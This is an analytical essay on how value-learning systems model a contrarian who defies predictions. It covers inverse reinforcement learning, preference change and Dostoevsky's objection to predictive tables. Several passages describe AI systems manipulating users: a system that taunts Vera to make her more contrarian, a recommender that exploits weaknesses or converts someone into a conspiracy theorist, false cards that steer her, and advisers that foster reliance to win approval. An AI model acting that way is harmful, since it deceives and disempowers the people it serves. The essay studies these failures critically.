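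In the strict version of Vera's wish, her dislike of being modelled is one of the facts she wants nobody to know, so she loses k as soon as a system learns it. The statement "Vera loses k for each fact anyone knows about her preferences, including this one" can be true without contradiction, even though she would rather nobody knew it.

If Vera instead doesn't mind a system knowing that she wants no model, just as a hotel guest doesn't mind people reading the "do not disturb" sign on her door, the system can learn that one fact, stop there and fully satisfy her wish.

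Nobody can deliberately give the strict Vera everything she wants, because they would have to know what she wants. But a café that keeps no records of any customer might do so by accident. A system that has already learned about her could at least delete what it has learned, which would stop it from frustrating her preference further but wouldn't undo the frustration so far.

In either version, the system can truthfully announce that she will drink coffee, because the announcement doesn't change her taste. But she learns from it that someone has modelled her, and her visitors may learn what she likes.

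All this assumes that the facts concern what she wants, and she can't change what she wants by drinking tea. If she instead minds anyone having a true model of what she does, she can make a model false by doing something else. When she sees a model that predicts coffee, she can drink tea, giving up 1 unit of taste to avoid losing k. If k exceeds 1, she behaves just as she would if she wanted to defy the card.

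### Wanting the opposite of whatever one is said to want

When Vera drinks tea to defy the card, she still likes coffee better and could happily sign a statement to that effect. A more thorough contrarian changes what she wants. If someone tells her that she wants coffee, she starts to want tea, and the other way round. Let m now be the drink that someone says she wants. Then

u(a, m) = 3 if a ≠ m, and u(a, m) = 2 if a = m.

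This is the formula for defying the card when c = 1 and the drinks taste equally good, so a person's choice of drink alone may not distinguish the two wishes. The statements the person accepts distinguish them better. "You like coffee better than tea" doesn't predict tonight's drink, so someone who only defies predictions can agree with it. The thorough contrarian rejects it, and would also reject "You like tea better than coffee". This follows from the diagonal argument, applied to wants instead of acts.

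The neighbour can still describe the pattern from outside with a table of what Vera wants after each message. But if someone describes the pattern to Vera by saying, "You want the opposite of whatever people say you want", she may start wanting to go along with people. The neighbour can add a row for that message too, but can't add a correct row for the table itself if Vera is going to read it.

A system that has just told her she wants coffee could try to satisfy her by handing her tea. But handing her the tea can be a way of telling her that she wants it, in which case she will then want coffee. It would be safer to leave both drinks on the counter and say nothing.

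### Whether this method could fit any behaviour

Each of these descriptions adds something to the outcome, and a critic could object that such additions can make any behaviour fit a utility function. Whatever Vera drinks under each card, we can give that drink a value of 1 and every other drink a value of 0, so that she maximises her utility. Saying that she has a utility function then tells us nothing about her.

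The economist Amartya Sen discussed the underlying problem in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A polite guest takes an apple if there are two in the bowl but leaves the last one for someone else. Her choices look inconsistent if the only outcomes are "apple" and "no apple", but not if taking the last apple is a separate outcome. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because he learns something about his host from the offer. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person cares about. In Vera's case, the available drinks stay the same, but the card changes what it means to take one.

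The philosopher John Broome considered a problem with this solution in *Weighing Goods* (1991). If we can divide outcomes however we like, the axioms of rational choice rule nothing out. Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple counts as a different outcome because it deprives someone else, but a change in the colour of the ink on Vera's card presumably does not. To apply the rule to Vera, though, we would have to agree on whether it is rational to enjoy proving a card wrong, and readers of *Notes from Underground* disagree about that.

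People who care about privacy raise the same difficulty. If Vera takes tea in company, she may like tea, or she may like coffee and want to hide it. *The empirical implications of privacy-aware choice* concludes that an observer who allows for such concerns can infer little about what people prefer, even under some fairly natural restrictions on how they value privacy. But a stricter model, in which the value of privacy is added to the value of the thing chosen, does have consequences that an observer can test.

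A similar restriction answers the objection about Vera. The observer should choose a formula with few parameters, fix their values in advance and use the formula to predict her response to messages she hasn't seen. Bjorndahl and colleagues offer a way to make the choice of formula precise. In their framework, a person can prefer one situation to another only if a chosen language can express the difference. If the language covers only the drink and whether the card names it, the colour of the ink can't affect her utility.

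Suppose there are three drinks and five cards: "coffee", "tea", "cocoa", "coffee or tea" and a blank. A person who picks one drink for each card can do so in 3⁵ = 243 ways, and the method of ones and zeros fits them all. Suppose instead that her utility consists only of a taste for each drink, plus a bonus c for taking a drink that the card doesn't name. If we ignore ties, this formula fits only 11 of the 243. In all 11, she takes her favourite drink whenever the card doesn't name it.

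The formula can also be wrong about a new card. Suppose Vera's earlier choices have fixed her tastes at 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1.5 for cocoa, and her bonus at 2. She has never seen the card "coffee or tea". The formula predicts that she will take cocoa, worth 3.5 with the bonus, over coffee, worth 3. If she takes coffee, the prediction is wrong, and the observer can't defend the formula by giving this card special values afterwards.

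Real people might well fail this test. A single fixed bonus can't explain why claimed accuracy mattered in the 1975 experiment with card designs. The observer could let the bonus grow with the claimed accuracy, but would then have to test the new formula on further messages.

The other wishes also lead to predictions that could turn out false. If Vera wants to be hard to predict, she should stop randomising when the neighbour goes on holiday. If she wants nobody to have a true model of her, she should pay as much to avoid a silent observer as to avoid one who posts cards, if both would learn the same facts. And if she wants the opposite of what people say she wants, someone could put her off cake by telling her she loves it.

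Even a formula that passed every test would leave out her reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that human motivation doesn't reduce to bare preferences, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Two people could lose the same k from being modelled, one because nobody asked her permission and the other because she finds any model demeaning. Asking for consent might satisfy only the first, and we can't tell from k which of the two she is.

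| Vera's wish | Can someone describe it? | Can someone announce a true prediction? | Can someone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To act against the forecast shown | Yes, with a utility over drinks and cards | Not one that names a drink | Yes, by posting a false card |
| To be hard to predict | Yes, if outcomes include the observer's beliefs | Only a probability, and only if she randomises to match it | Partly if the observer is accurate, and fully if the observer expects the wrong drink |
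| That nobody have a true model of her, except for knowing this wish | Yes | Yes, but it tells her that someone has modelled her | Yes, by learning of the wish and nothing more |
| That nobody have a true model of her, with no exceptions | Yes, but anyone who does so frustrates it | Yes, but it tells her that someone has modelled her | Only by someone who doesn't know of it |
| To want the opposite of whatever she is said to want | Yes, from outside | Not one that says which drink she wants | Yes, if the help doesn't imply what she wants |

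The answers about defying forecasts and being hard to predict assume that these wishes outweigh Vera's preference for coffee.

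## How value-learning systems misread contrarian behaviour

A utility function can describe most of Vera's wishes, but a system meant to serve her has to work them out from what she does. Standard value-learning methods assume that a person's choices don't depend on what the system shows her. Applied to Vera, they can infer that she doesn't care what she drinks, or even that she prefers tea.

### Fitting a noisy-rational planner

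Early inverse reinforcement learning methods searched for the reward function under which a person's behaviour most outperformed the alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that most researchers have since moved to a "noisily rational" planner, the Boltzmann model described in earlier sections.

The designer lists the possible situations and acts, then writes a reward function with unknown numbers in it. For any guess at those numbers, the planner calculates a probability for each act, taking into account the value of any later consequences. The system multiplies the probabilities of all the acts it has observed to get the likelihood of the guess, and searches for the numbers that maximize it.

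With two drinks and nothing else in the model, the only unknown is g, the amount by which Vera prefers coffee. At β = 1, the planner gives coffee a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−g)). If she has taken coffee on k evenings out of n, the likelihood is greatest when this probability equals k/n, so the estimate is

g = ln(k/(n − k)),

the logarithm of the odds of coffee. For example, a person who takes coffee on 73% of evenings gets an estimate of 1.

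### Leaving out the card

Suppose c = 2 and β = 1, and the system posts its best guess every evening. The card reads "coffee" if Vera has taken coffee on more than half of past evenings, and "tea" otherwise. The system's model of her does not include the card.

When the card reads "coffee", she takes coffee on only 27% of evenings, so her overall share of coffee falls until the system switches to "tea". She then takes coffee on 95% of evenings, and the share rises again. The share settles at 50%, with the card reading "coffee" on about 66% of evenings, and the system's estimate of g settles at zero.

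The choices determine only the product of β and g, so an estimate of zero could mean that Vera is indifferent or that her choices are entirely random. In either case, a system that shops for her might as well buy the cheaper drink.

The same woman produces very different estimates depending on how the system chooses its cards.

| Cards the system posts | Evenings on which Vera takes coffee | Estimated preference for coffee (true value: 1) |
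|---|---|---|
| Always "coffee" | 27% | −1 |
| Its best guess | 50% | 0 |
| "Coffee" or "tea" by coin toss | 61% | 0.45 |
| None | 73% | 1 |
| Always "tea" | 95% | 3 |

A system that always posts "coffee" concludes that she prefers tea by exactly as much as she really prefers coffee.

The designers could miss the mistake if they checked only how often she drinks coffee. Under the best-guess rule, the model predicts coffee on half of all evenings, and she drinks it equally often. They should instead compare each card with that evening's drink. The cards would be right about half the time if her choices were noise, but they are right on only 19% of evenings. If Vera never made random errors, the cards would always be wrong.

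### Putting the card into the model

Adding the bonus c to the reward function fixes the problem. At β = 1, the log-odds of coffee are then g − c under the card "coffee" and g + c under the card "tea". Her log-odds of −1 and 3 give g = 1 and c = 2, as in the earlier calculation.

A system that used the best-guess rule can make this correction from its old records if it kept a note of the cards. One that always posted "coffee" can't, because its single figure of −1 fits a Vera with g = 1 and c = 2, one with g = 4 and c = 5, or one with g = −1 and no contrarian streak. To tell them apart, it has to post some cards it expects to be wrong. The safest method is to choose each card by tossing a coin, because if the cards follow her recent choices, a gradual change in her taste could look like a reaction to the cards.

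A model with two unknowns can fit almost any two frequencies, so these data can't show that the model is wrong. Evenings with a blank card could show it, because the model predicts that she takes coffee on 73% of them. If she took it on only 50%, her taste gap would be zero and the cards would affect her unequally, with "coffee" pushing her away from coffee by 1 and "tea" pushing her away from tea by 3. A hundred evenings of each kind would be enough to estimate g and c to within about 0.5 and to tell 73% from 50%.

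The blank evenings reveal her taste only if she believes that nobody is predicting her. If she suspects that the system has made a hidden prediction, she may try to prove it wrong instead.

### Whether defiance is a value or a bias

The estimate c = 2 still doesn't show whether Vera enjoys defying the card or does it by reflex. Both accounts predict 27%, 95% and 73%, so watching her for longer won't distinguish them.

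Armstrong and Mindermann describe three further explanations, which they call degenerate, that would fit any consistent behaviour. If Vera makes no random errors, they are as follows.

| Reward function | Planner | How a system would help her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Follows her response function regardless of reward | By doing anything at all, since nothing matters to her |
| 1 for whatever she does under each card, 0 for anything else | Takes the act with the highest reward | By leaving her alone, since she is always right |
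| −1 for whatever she does under each card, 0 for anything else | Takes the act with the lowest reward | By giving her the other drink every time |

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably exclude these. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the reward function and the planner. Any such program for Vera can also produce her response function by applying the planner to the reward function. Turning a response function into a degenerate explanation takes only a few more lines of code, so the degenerate explanations are always close to the shortest possible.

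Favouring the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite either. If we put a minus sign in front of every value in Vera's table and assume that she chooses the lowest value, we get a program of almost the same length that predicts the same behaviour. A system that used this version would try to arrange for her to drink tea under the card "tea", the outcome she likes least.

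They also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record the strength of each bias. For instance, it would need to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The whole argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic account was very short. In Vera's case, the bonus and the reflex each take about one line, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either.

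Yet people judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they can't have derived from observation alone. One example, from *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022), is the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry, and that this is bad. If Vera grins as she pours her tea, a friend will assume that she enjoys defying the card. If she groans and asks why she always does this, the friend will call it a bad habit. A system can use the same clues only if its designers build in the assumption that grins are a sign of getting what one wants.

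Looking at how a person decides might also help. In a poker example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she is winning. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has an even better hand. An observer who could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner would know which motive she had. But to see this in a human brain, the observer would first need to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

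*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, an essay on value learning, argues that better prediction won't supply this knowledge. A system trained only to predict people will tend towards ever more detailed descriptions of them, in which "wants" may not appear as separate items. A reader replied that people learn each other's values even though their brains also encode the world differently. That is a fair objection to pessimism about learning values in general, but it doesn't settle whether the system should count Vera's defiance as a value.

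### When a system acts on a bias

If Vera's defiance is a reflex, others can exploit it. A café that wants to sell her tea need only post the card "coffee".

Gorman and Armstrong simulated this kind of exploitation with a video recommender that chose one of 1,000 videos for each user every day. Each user had five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. Both affected how likely the user was to finish a video, but users benefited only when a video matched their preferences.

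A recommender with complete information about its users, designed to maximise viewing, got them to finish about 77% of its videos. Their average benefit was −2.4, meaning they would have been better off doing something else. A recommender that chose the best video for each user had only about 46% of its videos finished, but gave an average benefit of about 3. These numbers depend on the researchers' choice of formulas, but they show how a system that treats a weakness as a preference can appear more successful than one that serves people well.

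A system that recognises the weakness can still do harm. If it is confident that Vera's defiance is a bias, the obvious way to help her is to lock away the tea. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot trying to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

Under one proposed test, a system has overridden someone's preferences if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves her reward function badly. If Vera's defiance is a bias, the card "coffee" fails the test because it leads her to drink tea when she prefers coffee. The false card "tea" passes whether her defiance is a value or a bias, because she gets her coffee either way, plus the bonus if she enjoys defiance.

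But she may still resent the false card once she realises what it is for. People often mind being manoeuvred into a situation more than ending up there by themselves. The test misses this because it measures only how well things turn out. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture "self-determination".

Other preferences are also hard to divide into a reward function and a planner. A religious believer may avoid sceptical arguments because she wants to go on believing. She might answer "no" if asked whether she wants to doubt and "yes" if asked whether she wants to learn the truth. Someone may know that a roller coaster is safe but ride it for the feeling of danger, so a system that corrected this feeling as a mistake would spoil the ride.

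A designer could account for Vera's resentment at being steered by making the reward depend on both what the card says and why the system posted it. But the system could learn how strong this resentment is only from evenings when she noticed the steering, and on those evenings her ordinary wish to defy the card might also change what she did.

### Asking people to confirm what the system has inferred

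A system could ask Vera whether her defiance is a value or a bias. According to *Learning (meta-)preferences*, something should count as a bias only if the person endorses calling it one. Most people would agree that their procrastination is a bias. But Vera may deny whichever answer someone gives her about her defiance, whether they call it a bias or a value.

The essay suggests using data the system can't influence, such as a person's behaviour over the past year, to stop the system from steering her answers. This data would show what she wanted last year, which may no longer be what she wants. It would help with Vera only if it included evenings with and without predictions from someone else.

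A simpler method is to show people the system's inferences and treat rejection as a sign of error. Suppose the designers assume that people reject 10% of true statements about themselves and 90% of false ones. The system assigns an 80% probability to Vera preferring coffee and shows her that inference, which she rejects. The odds that she prefers coffee fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. The system then shows her the inference that she prefers tea, and when she rejects that too, the probability that she prefers coffee returns to 80%. If she rejects every inference, the probability can alternate between these two values forever.

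The designers wrongly assumed that Vera reacts to true and false statements as other people do. They could measure her reactions by showing her a mix of the system's real inferences and altered ones that reverse the preference, so that "prefers coffee" becomes "prefers tea". The rates below are invented to show how the results might look.

| Real inferences she rejects | Altered inferences she rejects | Likely explanation |
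|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | The inferences are mostly right and she answers candidly |
| 90% | 10% | The inferences are mostly wrong and she answers candidly |
| 95% | 95% | She rejects whatever the system tells her |
| 10% | 10% | She accepts whatever the system tells her |
| 60% | 95% | The inferences are mostly right, but she is reluctant to admit it |

If she rejects 95% of both kinds, a rejection is no evidence of whether a statement is true, and the system should stay 80% confident that she likes coffee. The person in the last row is easier to learn from. She accepts 40% of the real inferences and 5% of the altered ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that a statement is true by about eight. A rejection lowers those odds by about a third.

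In the comparison, someone who deliberately hides her preferences by rejecting true statements and accepting false ones looks the same as a candid person with an inaccurate profile. Sealed predictions could expose her. If a statement she rejects keeps predicting what she does when nobody shows her a card, her rejection is weak evidence against the statement.

Showing people altered profiles without warning would be deceptive, so the designers should explain beforehand that some statements are altered. The warning may also make the answers more honest, because Vera can't contradict the system if she doesn't know which statement is the system's own. But a person who refuses to be categorised may still reject both the original statement and the altered one.

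### People who adjust their behaviour for an algorithm

Many people who aren't contrarian also change what they do when a system is learning from them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Participants listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them.

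Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, and the second group 6.4. Participants who were told nothing about the algorithm fell in between.

The researchers had also told half of the participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. This group liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster. The effect on likes and dislikes was about three times as large among people who often used music services, who probably had more to gain from good recommendations.

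The group that expected the algorithm to track listening time may have used fewer likes because they thought likes no longer mattered. This behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to please the experimenters, because their instructions to that group hadn't mentioned likes. But the experiment measured averages, so we can't tell how many people adapted or whether some reacted in opposite directions.

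In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described adapting to algorithms in their everyday lives. That figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied a lot between sessions. One participant, who wrote "I try to be purposefully unpredictable", clicked "like" on videos they disliked and even left the room while some were playing, so that YouTube wouldn't "pigeonhole" them.

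This resembles a contrarian preference, but the participant explained that they wanted to see new things and avoid repetitive recommendations, so being unpredictable was a way to get better videos. We could test this explanation by offering a service that predicted the person accurately and used its predictions to recommend a wide variety of videos. A strategic user should be happy with it, while someone who wanted nobody to have a true model of them would still object.

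Other participants misreported their tastes to help the algorithm. One hated a song but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and wanted more punk music. A learner that took the thumbs-up literally would be wrong about the song but right about the genre. Cen and colleagues warn that companies comparing algorithms can misread such signals. Users may click "like" more often under a new algorithm to correct its worse recommendations.

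People may also want an AI system to learn better behaviour than their own. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for between $1 and $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU.

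People who believed that their decisions would train an AI system were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this reduced their own reward. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, by the same researchers, reports that people do this even when the training does not benefit them.

Suppose a woman receives an offer of $1 out of $6. The unfairness bothers her as much as losing 80 cents would, so she normally accepts. If teaching fairness to an AI is worth another 50 cents to her, she rejects the offer when she knows the AI is learning from her. A system that doesn't account for her wish to teach will infer that the unfairness alone bothers her as much as losing more than a dollar. Her preference is partly self-referential because it concerns what the system learns from her, even though she has no wish to be unpredictable.

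Observing people when they know that nobody is training a system may not solve the problem. WashU reports that participants kept up their changed behaviour even after the researchers told them their decisions were no longer training the AI. If habits last in this way, Vera's evenings with a blank card could also be misleading. After weeks of defying the card "coffee", she might keep drinking tea for a while, and the system would underestimate how much she likes coffee.

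### Systems that change the preferences they measure

So far, the system has changed what Vera does but not what she values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a framework for cases in which it changes both. In its "dynamic reward" model, a person can be in any one of several mental states, each with its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

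In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one. Converting him therefore raises the total whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead, even though the original Bob never wanted it.

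The system could have a similar incentive to make Vera more contrarian. When her bonus for defiance, c, is 2, the false card "tea" gives her an evening worth 5. Suppose the system instead posts "coffee, as always" for a week. She drinks tea in annoyance, for 4 an evening, and by the end of the week c has risen to 3. From then on, the false card "tea" gives her an evening worth 6. The week of taunting loses 7 points in total and each later evening gains 1, so taunting her produces a higher total if the system plans more than two weeks ahead.

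By Vera's original values, the later evenings are still worth only 5, and the taunting is a pure loss. A system rewarded for accurate cards would have the opposite incentive, to wear down her defiance until c fell below 1, because the card "coffee" would then be true.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for people whose preferences can change, and found flaws in all of them. One objective adds up people's ratings as they give them, which can reward the system for changing their preferences. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this. Judging everything by a person's final preferences is worse, because the system can then gain by changing them even if it plans only one step ahead. The usual methods of training chatbots on human feedback resemble this second objective, since people judge an answer after reading it.

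A system that judges everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way and pull him back if he loses interest. The most cautious objective allows only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system, and in Bob's case the only such policy is to do nothing.

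Making the system plan less far ahead would remove the incentive to taunt Vera for a week, but it can create other problems. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, because it ignores the trust it loses later.

The framework also fits the thorough contrarian, who starts to want tea when someone tells her that she wants coffee. Showing her the system's estimate puts her in a state where the estimate is wrong, so asking her to confirm it changes the preference the question was meant to measure.

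Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that people partly construct their preferences as they interact with the world, and that asking people what they want is itself an intervention. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to an identity, and general values. In these terms, Vera's taste for coffee is a short-term want, but her defiance could be part of how she sees herself. A system that gave both the same kind of weight in one reward function would miss this difference.

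They propose that designers should control how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, and that the resulting changes should, among other things, be ones people endorse on reflection. This standard would count against a system that taunted Vera into greater defiance if she later regretted the change. But to apply it, the system has to find out whether she endorses the change, and she may reject whatever answer the system suggests.

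## How far a system should respect the refusal to be modelled

The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864) thinks that every list of what people want leaves out the wish to choose for themselves, and that people will sometimes harm themselves to satisfy it. This gives designers a reason to take someone seriously when she rejects every description of herself, rather than treat her as a source of bad data.

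### Dostoevsky's missing advantage

The narrator is attacking rational egoism, which the Russian radical Nikolai Chernyshevsky had promoted in his novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863). According to this doctrine, people always pursue what they believe is in their interest, and their real interests never conflict. People who understood their interests properly would therefore behave well.

The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* imagines that scientists have found the laws behind human desires and printed tables, like tables of logarithms, that give everyone's actions in advance. A person would then be no more than a piano key, which sounds when someone presses it. The narrator predicts that even a man with every comfort would do something harmful and stupid just to prove that he is not a piano key.

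In the translation that The Atlas Society's *Dostoevsky, Nietzsche, and Ayn Rand's Moral Triad* quotes, he calls free choice the advantage "which does not fit into any classification". He admits that free choice can agree with reason. What he wants is the right to want something foolish. His argument has four steps:

1. The tables list interests such as comfort, wealth and peace, and give the act that serves them best in each situation.
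2. People also have an interest in choosing for themselves, and it can outweigh all the others.
3. The tables leave this interest out.
4. People will therefore sometimes reject the act that the tables recommend, and may have good reason to.

Dostoevsky may not have agreed with all of this. Scanlan, in *The Case against Rational Egoism in Dostoevsky's Notes from Underground*, points out that Dostoevsky often attacked Chernyshevsky's circle in his letters and notebooks, but we can't assume his characters speak for him. The Atlas Society cites Scanlan for the claim that Dostoevsky did share the narrator's view.

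The second step probably does not apply to everyone. Most gifts in the dictator game stayed within the predicted range, and many people liked reading an AI system's account of their values. But a system with millions of users will have some who resemble the narrator.

### Adding freedom to the table

We could answer the narrator by adding the missing interest to the tables. Vera's table already includes a bonus for defiance, and it correctly predicts which drink she will choose for every card. A forecaster who keeps the table private can therefore accept the first two steps and correct the omission.

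The narrator's opponents also want to use the tables to arrange people's lives, and the correction changes how they should do it. Suppose choosing for herself is worth 2 to Vera, whatever she chooses. If a planner hands her coffee, she gets 3. If the planner leaves coffee and tea on the counter, she gets 5 by taking coffee and 4 by taking tea. The planner should therefore leave both out, even if it is certain that she will take coffee. The corrected table supports much of the narrator's case, because nobody can satisfy Vera's interest in choosing by picking the best drink for her.

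This will not satisfy him if he minds that anyone could work out his choice at all, and each improvement to the table will frustrate him more. He has the strict version of the wish that nobody have a true model of him, and only someone who doesn't know about that wish can fully satisfy it. Designers can respect his wish to choose, but the most they can do about his wish to be unknown is to learn less about him.

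His rebellion also gives up more than freedom requires. If Vera is free because she could take tea, she is just as free on the evenings when she takes coffee. She needs tea only to prove her freedom, and she loses 1 in taste each time she does. If she has to prove it every evening, the card determines what she drinks.

### Steering a contrarian

Someone who always does the opposite of what others say depends on them as much as someone who always obeys. A system can get the determined Vera to take tea just by posting "coffee", though this would not work on the mild Vera.

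We can measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose the system tosses a fair coin each evening to choose the card. The card then carries one bit about what the determined Vera will drink, as it would for a person who always obeyed it, but none about what the mild Vera will drink.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies how much power an AI system can gain when it can only give advice. In the model, a person follows the advice in a fraction ε of cases and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. A determined contrarian never follows the advice, so a designer who measured only compliance would set ε to zero and conclude that the contrarian was safe from influence. Oberman deliberately leaves out people who use a message to form a different plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that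 there is traffic ahead. Designers would need to add this kind of response before applying the model to Vera.

He measures a person's power by what she can guarantee for herself no matter what the adviser says. This follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, under which a slave with a kind master is still unfree. A system that could steer Vera would therefore have power over her even if it posted a blank card every night.

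A café that posts "coffee" to sell her more tea is manipulating her. A system that posts "tea" gives her coffee and the pleasure of defiance, for a total of 5, but it is manipulating her too. It gets her to choose coffee by deliberately misleading her into believing that someone expects her to take tea. She thinks she is defying the system when she is carrying out its plan. If choosing for herself matters to her, she has lost something that the total doesn't include, even if she never finds out.

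Her consent could change this. If Vera enjoys the game and so asks the system to provoke her into having coffee, the false card no longer deceives her about its purpose. It may also stop working, which would suggest that the earlier cards depended on her not knowing their purpose.

A system can't use her approval to check whether it is steering her. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Oberman proves that an adviser rewarded for approval can gain by first making a person more reliant on it. In one of his examples, doing this never increases the adviser's reward in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen, so a fifteen-round trial would miss the problem.

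### Telling a lasting value from a passing reaction

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes between having a desire and wanting that desire to move you. One of his examples is an addict who wants a drug but would rather be moved by his desire to resist it. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he doesn't endorse. Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict who is happy to be moved by his craving.

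If Vera would gladly take a pill that cured her of defying cards, she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and on his view a system has reason to help her avoid whatever sets off her defiance. If she would refuse the pill, she resembles his willing addict, and on the same view the system has reason to protect her defiance.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than any other. Vera may have picked up hers from her parents or from last night's argument. We could ask whether she endorses it, but the same question would arise about that endorsement. Frankfurt thought a decisive commitment could end the series, though this leaves open why that commitment should be the one that counts.

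David Velleman's *Epistemic Freedom* (1989) helps explain why a person who is still deciding need not accept a prediction as settled. If Vera concludes that it will rain, her conclusion has no effect on the weather. If she concludes that she will have tea, or that she will have coffee, her conclusion is normally an intention, and it leads her to have that drink. Since either conclusion would make itself true, she may adopt either without first finding evidence for it. Velleman thought this was compatible with her choice being determined all along.

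So the neighbour should believe a card with an excellent record, while Vera can reasonably treat the question as open. She can refuse to let a prediction decide for her and still take the coffee it predicted, although the underground narrator seems to think that refusing means proving the prediction wrong. Her refusal gives her a sensible reason to ask the system not to announce an answer while she is deciding, but no reason to think that the neighbour's sealed answer is wrong.

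This freedom has limits. A smoker who has broken ten resolutions to quit can't make the eleventh succeed just by concluding that it will, so she would be unwise to cancel her order for nicotine patches.

The system could learn whether Vera values her defiance by letting her choose in advance whether to keep the card. Her drinks alone can't show whether her defiance is a value or a reflex, because of the ambiguity between planner and reward. Suppose the card would read "coffee" every evening next month, and she can pay to keep it or to have it removed. If she enjoys defying it, she gets tea worth 4 with the card and coffee worth 3 without it, so she would pay up to 1 an evening to keep it. If her defiance is a reflex, the card leads her to tea worth only 2 instead of coffee worth 3, so she would pay up to 1 an evening to remove it.

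She drinks the same things in both cases but pays for opposite arrangements. The test assumes she can foresee her reaction and that her choice about the card is not also a reflex. If she would also pay to stop the neighbour's sealed predictions, she probably objects to being modelled as well as to the card.

The system should repeat the offer over several months, when she is in different moods and with cards from different senders. If her defiance disappears when the wording becomes less pushy, it was probably reactance. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that hunger, arousal and scarcity change what people want, and that people often plan to wait for a larger reward but take a smaller one when the moment comes. A choice she makes well before the evening is therefore better evidence of what she values than one she makes with the card in front of her.

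Stability and sacrifice can still be misleading evidence of what a person values. Kanwal and Tran also describe research in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. Months of drinking tea could therefore create the taste that the system appears to have discovered. People also persist with failing plans because they have already invested in them, and addicts pay a great deal for drugs they wish they didn't want. A large sacrifice shows that Vera's motive is strong, but it is better evidence of a value if she chose it in advance, kept choosing it and doesn't regret it.

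### Hiding, showing or switching off the model

Designers can respond to a refusal in at least five ways. The table shows how each would suit three versions of Vera.

| Design | She enjoys defying predictions | She defies them by reflex | She minds anyone having a model of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep predictions sealed | Takes coffee but has nothing to defy | Takes coffee | Is still modelled |
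| Post probabilities | Can't prove the card wrong in one evening | May still react | Is modelled and reminded of it |
| Disclose on request | Can ask for a prediction to defy | Takes coffee if she doesn't ask first | Is still modelled |
| Let her switch modelling off | Takes coffee but has nothing to defy | Takes coffee | Is satisfied if the system keeps only her refusal |
| Widen her options without inferring her wants | Can defy any suggestions it makes | May react to suggestions | May still be modelled in part |

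If the system seals its predictions, Vera can decide undisturbed by them, and the system can still use them to keep enough coffee in the house. But she can't correct a prediction she never sees, or notice that someone is using it to steer her. The system could tell her what it predicts and why it needs to, then open the envelopes at the end of each month. But after seeing thirty slips marked "coffee", she could guess the next month's predictions, which would make them harder to keep secret.

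Posting a probability avoids the need to keep a prediction secret. However, the probability can be accurate for a single determined contrarian only if her choices are partly random, and she may find a percentage as presumptuous as a prediction of which drink she will choose.

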